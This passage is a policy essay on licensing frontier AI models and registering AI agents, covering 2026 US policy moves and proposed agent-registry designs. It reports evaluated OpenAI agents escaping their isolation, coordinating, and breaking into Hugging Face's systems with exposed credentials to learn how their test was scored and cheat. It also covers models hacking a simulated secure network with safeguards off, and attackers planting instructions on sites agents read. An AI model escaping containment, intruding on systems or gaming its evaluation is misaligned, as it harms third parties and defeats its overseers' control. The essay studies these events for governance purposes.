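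Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai who had given feedback on the paper, replied within days in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He argued that the maker of a general-purpose model, like the maker of a computer, cannot guarantee that nobody will use it to do harm. A regulator that required such a guarantee would end up restricting who could have the full model. A few companies and governments would have it, everyone else would be limited to the products those few chose to offer, and the difference in power could be enormous. He preferred to regulate harmful uses.

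Anderljung and colleagues respond to the worry about concentrated power by proposing subsidies for small developers, action against companies that abuse their dominance, and wide access to low-risk systems. These would help start-ups but do little about Howard's main concern, the gap between those who hold the full model and those who do not. His argument is weaker against a deployment licence for a closed model, since the developer already keeps the weights and the licence only delays public access. It is strongest for open-weight models. The 2023 paper calls open release an important public good but proposes delaying it for dangerous models until it is safe, which may never happen for some of them.

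American law is a further obstacle, because courts there are very suspicious of any rule that requires official permission to publish. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing scheme should include free-speech protections anyway. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, concludes that recent Supreme Court rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. Some supporters of licensing want much stricter rules than either of Hadfield's papers proposes. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) proposes letting developers release frontier models, open or closed, only once the government can assure the public that they are safe, and letting researchers publish their findings only after the government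 declassifies them.

### Whether the condition for licensing has been met

The best evidence of potential large-scale harm is in cybersecurity, one of the dangers the 2023 paper named. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. The institute had tested whether the two OpenAI models could break into its hardest simulated company network, which was well secured and had no planted weakness. Both succeeded without human help in every completed run, and both did original security research in the process. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had never succeeded. The institute had reported only in April that a model had beaten its small, weakly defended network for the first time.

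The attack was easier than it would usually be because the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The result is still strong evidence of potential harm, which is all the condition requires. The models also meet the paper's further requirement that a model add to what people could already do without it, since very few attackers could do such work for $168. On the paper's four-level scale, the models seem to belong with the vaccine assistant, which is useful, dangerous, and fit for release only if its safeguards hold. A deployment licence would therefore depend mainly on tests of the safeguards, which the institute had switched off for this experiment.

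It is more debatable whether other kinds of regulation are inadequate. *Even After an AI Cyberattack* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, thinks existing cyber laws are probably sufficient. His view carries some weight because he gave it after OpenAI's own agents had attacked his company. But those laws mostly punish intrusions after they happen, and the 2023 paper reserves its strictest measures for harms too serious to put right afterwards. Congress has also not tried the intermediate option of binding safety duties with fines.

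The July attack came from agents under evaluation inside OpenAI, so a deployment licence alone would not have prevented it. The attack supports the paper's argument for duties during development. But giving models to government testers would not remove the danger. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI, 2026) reports that the UK institute, like OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents that summer.

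On this evidence, the condition appears to be met for the few models with the strongest cyber abilities, at least for requirements on containment and safeguard testing. The cyber results do not show that it is met for other dangers, and they do not provide the agreed standards and expert staff that the paper says should come first. Models now beat the institute's hardest network every time, so the institute can no longer use that network to compare how dangerous they are.

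### Washington's moves in 2026

The US government began to control model releases in June 2026 without passing a licensing law. An executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release, and it expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) argued that the order outlined a workable system that only needed to be made mandatory. In *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, Heath (2026) objected that the order relied on broad executive discretion and bypassed ordinary rulemaking.

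Within days, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to halt foreign use of Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, which forced the company to withdraw them until 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system. He notes that the administration had not published its framework by October, so outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether companies could still share models with foreign governments.

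No public standard limited the government's power of suspension in this episode. The 2023 paper warned that narrow political interests might abuse control over frontier AI, and a secret framework makes such abuse hard to detect. In *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, Hendrix (2026) treats the episode as further evidence that the industry needs a more stable system. The episode also weakens one argument for Hadfield's registry, because the government stopped two closed models without a register. It could do so because a single American company controlled access to them. The off-switch would be most useful against foreign developers, whom Washington cannot simply order to stop.

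Congress is considering explicit controls on AI. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, which is what the 2023 paper means by a deployment licence. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, as the *Science* paper proposed. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, much as the 2023 paper suggested that developers avoid large jumps between models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, but it too would let the government block dangerous models. None of the three had become law by 4 December.

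Hadfield does not appear to have commented publicly on the executive order, the action against Anthropic or Schiff's bill. In an August 2026 article responding to the attack on Hugging Face, she and two colleagues propose ways to identify AI agents but do not mention licences for the models that run them (Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu, 2026).

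## Registering AI agents so that someone can be held responsible

Officials would use a registry of frontier models and keep most of its contents confidential. Hadfield's registry of AI agents would be for anyone who deals with an agent and may later need to sue over what it did. She describes model registration as making AI legible to the state, and agent registration as making it legible to the courts. People outside government must therefore be able to use an agent registry, at least after something has gone wrong.

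### The argument from company registration

A company that does business in an American state must register a unique name, an address and someone who will accept legal papers on its behalf. A cheated customer can look up that person and start a lawsuit by delivering the complaint to them, without finding out who owns the company. In *How to prevent millions of invisible law-free AI agents*, Hadfield (2024) objected that an AI agent could start trading without registering any of these details.

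In her *Fortune* article that October, Hadfield borrowed an example from Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft. An agent told to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website might spend months signing contracts, paying bills and perhaps hiring people. A supplier it cheated could try to sue the user who gave the instruction, but might not find them, or might spend more on the search than the debt was worth. The user could also argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did. Hadfield expected courts to have great difficulty holding users responsible in such cases.

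Hadfield proposed that governments require AI agents to register before they trade online on their own, and require anyone who deals with an agent to verify its registration. The next step would be to make a named person or business legally responsible for each agent.

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Chan, Wei and colleagues, with Hadfield as one of three senior authors, broke the idea into technical parts. Identity binding confirms who a person or company is and links them to an agent. A certificate records a claim about the agent, such as which tools it can use. An agent ID identifies one running instance, with its own user and memory, and can include both the identity binding and certificates. They compared identity binding to a car's licence plate and suggested that an intermediary could hold the owner's name and release it when needed. They were less prescriptive than Hadfield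 had been. They wanted it to be possible, but not always compulsory, to link agents to legal persons, and left open whether anyone should keep a registry of IDs.

Hadfield's 2026 article again calls for a legal requirement to register agents, but leaves legislatures to decide who pays for an agent's mistakes. If they make the user or the model's developer strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of fault, the registry must identify that party. If they let people sue the agent itself, the registry must record the agent's own identity and assets. A government could start the registry before choosing, but only if it recorded enough information for either rule.

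### The August 2026 design

On 8 and 9 August 2026, 25 people from universities, AI companies, regulators and standards bodies met at a workshop hosted by Hadfield and the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. Hadfield, the center's director Dan Hendrycks and other colleagues published the resulting design.

1. The agent's principal, the person or organisation it acts for, registers it with a third-party registry.
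2. The registry issues a "pairwise pseudonymous identifier", which the agent can show without revealing who its principal is.
3. The registry also stores a profile of the agent. This names the principal, the agent's provider and the models it runs on, and sets out what the principal has authorised it to do.
4. A counterparty decides how much to check. It may ignore identity, confirm that the identifier exists or, if the agent permits, ask for parts of the profile.
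5. A neutral party holds the sensitive data in escrow and discloses it through due process of law if the agent causes harm.

Hadfield and colleagues want stricter checks for riskier acts, such as opening a bank account, renting AI chips or synthesising biological materials.

In existing login standards, "pairwise" means that each counterparty sees a different identifier, so two shops cannot combine their records on one customer. If the workshop meant the same, ten people harmed by one agent could not discover that the same agent was responsible. The registry could discover this, but Hadfield and colleagues do not say that it must check.

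### An unpaid order

Suppose a reseller registers a purchasing agent and authorises it to spend up to $50,000. The agent orders $40,000 of headphones on 30 days' credit, for delivery to a rented warehouse. The manufacturer's software confirms the agent's identifier and looks up its spending limit in the registry, but not the reseller's name.

Nobody pays the manufacturer, the warehouse is empty, and the agent no longer answers messages. The manufacturer sues an unnamed defendant, as American courts often allow, and asks the judge to order disclosure. The escrow holder releases the reseller's name and address, the manufacturer serves its papers there, and the case proceeds as an ordinary dispute over a bill. If the reseller claims that the agent acted without permission, the manufacturer can produce the registry's record of the $50,000 limit.

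Registration gives the manufacturer someone to sue, but that defendant may not have the money to pay. *Agents, Inc* (Werbach, 2026) proposes three levels of registration. The highest would require a surety bond, which guarantees that someone else will pay if the agent's side does not.

The August design also works poorly for small debts. If the order had been worth $400, getting the reseller's name through a judge would have cost more than the headphones. Hadfield herself made this complaint about tracing in 2024. With a public register, the manufacturer could have found the name in minutes. A supplier could avoid the problem by demanding the name before giving credit, but a stranger harmed by the agent would have had no chance to ask for it first.

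### Public or private registries

In a footnote to her 2026 article, Hadfield says that private schemes can manage relations only between the parties to a transaction and among their own members. She writes that "public registration would be required" to cover third parties and to avoid a patchwork of separate schemes. The August design, by contrast, needs no new law or government body and could start with companies adopting existing technical standards.

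The two versions are compatible because one could follow the other. Companies could first build private registries and find out what works, and a legislature could later make registration compulsory and license the registries, much as Hadfield proposes licensing private regulators.

Hadfield's article and the August design still differ on what a finished system should do. The August design lets a counterparty ignore an agent's identity, whereas Hadfield's article relies on a legal duty to check it. Without that duty, revoking an agent's registration would not stop others from trading with it. Hadfield also proposes a public record of who answers for an agent, while the August design keeps that information private until a court or similar authority intervenes. A law could resolve this second difference by requiring public entries for agents that run businesses and allowing pseudonyms for personal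 shopping agents. Hadfield seems to have written her article around mid-2025, and the later August piece reports a group's work, so it is unclear whether she has changed her mind.

A voluntary scheme may also attract untrustworthy members. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that the certified sites were less trustworthy than the others. In *How to Count AIs* (2026), Arbel, Goldstein and Salib expect suppliers and lenders to favour registered agents but doubt that market demand will be enough. Werbach is more hopeful, because he would reward registration with limited liability. A private registry is a reasonable start for agents that only trade, but the argument in Hadfield's footnote is stronger when agents could harm strangers.

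### Copies, mergers and agents without a principal

Arbel and colleagues imagine a homeowner who asks an AI assistant to speed up the internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself and consults agents built on other companies' models. Three months later the FBI arrives, because one of the agents used a defence contractor's network. By then some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can say which was responsible. Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identification, which links an act to a human, from "thick" identification, which tells agents apart as actors with stable goals of their own.

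Hadfield's registry mostly needs a thin kind of identity, which can survive copying. If every copy carries a link to the original's registration, the same principal is responsible for all of them. So Hadfield and colleagues want IDs to record an agent's ancestry, whether the agent exists for 20 milliseconds or 20 years.

Mergers are harder because the August design doesn't settle who pays if agents belonging to two companies merge and the merged agent breaks a contract. Hadfield's answer in 2024 was that law routinely draws artificial boundaries, for instance by requiring a partnership to dissolve formally before it can disappear. This is convincing for liability, since a legislature could make both companies liable, but less so for revocation, because a principal whose agent lost its registration could register a copy a minute later. The penalty would have to apply to the principal or to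 the underlying software.

An agent with no principal cannot register, so the registry gives people harmed by such an agent nobody to sue. The registry can only help exclude the agent, and only if banks and companies that rent out chips refuse to deal with unregistered agents. Hadfield and colleagues warn that such an agent might turn to cryptocurrency, which has no identity checks built in. They suggest that developers train agents not to use cryptocurrency without human authorisation, which would help only as long as the agents followed that training.

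### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. They got into the company's production systems between 11 and 13 July, using login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed.

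The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's technical report describes how the two companies found out. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, an alert about other activity on OpenAI's systems prompted an internal investigation. On 20 July OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored online. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account. OpenAI publicly disclosed its models' involvement on 21 July.

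A registry would probably have made little difference. The agents were using other people's credentials and had no reason to show an identifier. OpenAI had not deployed them, so a rule for agents that trade online would not have required it to register them. A registry can identify the company responsible for an agent, but it does not ensure that the company monitors it. OpenAI learned what its agents had done only about a week after the attack, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

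The case also shows why identifying the principal matters more than identifying the individual agent. METR found that agents chose their own names and delegated work to one another. The agent that started the main message board was succeeded by another, which sent out hundreds of assignments. Working out what each of the 700 agents did would be very difficult, but a court deciding who should pay Hugging Face could largely skip that step because all of them belonged to OpenAI.

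Hadfield and colleagues acknowledge that investigators traced the attack, and argue that a malicious operator would be harder to trace. That is true, but such an operator would also not register honestly, so the incident is a better argument for tracing than for registration.

In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) propose a way to trace unregistered agents. Many capable agents run on a model hosted by a vendor, which logs each request under an account. An investigator plants distinctive text where the agent will read it, such as an unusual reference code in a support message, and asks the vendor to search its logs from that time for the text. If the agent's operator filters out such codes, the investigator instead uses features the agent needs for its task, such as a web page's subject and layout.

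This method does not reveal anyone's identity in advance, but it requires the vendor to cooperate and does not cover agents whose operators host the model themselves. In July, it could have worked only if OpenAI had searched the logs of its internal tests as well as its customers' accounts.

### Privacy and evasion

Chan and colleagues warn that reduced anonymity could endanger personal safety and discourage whistleblowers. Attackers could also use leaked records to find out which agents handle valuable business and which websites they visit, then plant malicious instructions on those sites. The August design partly addresses these risks with pseudonyms, escrow and lighter checks for minor transactions. These measures should be adequate protection from a curious merchant, but they are weaker against a hacker or government that gains access to the registry itself, because somebody still has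 to store the link between each agent and its principal. Even people who never use agents might have to prove that they are human.

Fraudsters could steal an ID or register through a shell company. Arbel and colleagues add that even careful users would prefer their agents to be hard to trace, since any agent might make them liable. Hadfield's buyer-verification rule is a good response for agents that trade, because they lose business whenever an honest counterparty refuses them. But the counterparty must recognise that it is dealing with an agent, and Chan and colleagues note that the usual tests for telling humans from software are unreliable. For large transactions, the simplest solution may be to identify every customer, as banks do.

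### Suing the agent itself

A legal person can own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. An AI agent can be registered without becoming a legal person, because its principal can answer for it. Personhood would require registration, however, since a court would need to know which agent it was dealing with and what the agent owned.

Hadfield wrote in 2024 that legal personhood for AI agents would probably be necessary in a world with more agents than people, and in her 2026 article she saw a reasonable chance of it. She reasons from company law, where tracing every transaction to the individuals behind a business is expensive and holding one person responsible for another's unforeseeable acts can seem unreasonable. She adds that an agent with legal personhood would need assets or insurance.

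Hadfield and colleagues are more doubtful in the August article. They say that existing law on liability, property and companies can already provide accountability, and that principals might use agents to escape their debts. In the headphones example, suing an agent that owned $5,000 would leave the manufacturer $35,000 short.

Arbel and colleagues propose the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI agents run. A national registry would list the company's owners and the limits on each agent's authority, such as a $10,000 cap on what it can commit the company to. A counterparty could check these details in a fraction of a second. Arbel and colleagues expect the agents to obey the law because fines would take resources they need. The July agents would have been hard to deter this way, since they were pursuing a test score and owned nothing that a court could take.

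Argentina's Congress is considering a bill from President Javier Milei to create legal persons of this kind, and a similar proposal appeared in Delaware in July 2026. The standard profile in the August design has no field for an agent's assets or insurance, so a registry built on it would need to add one before anyone could safely rely on suing the agent alone.
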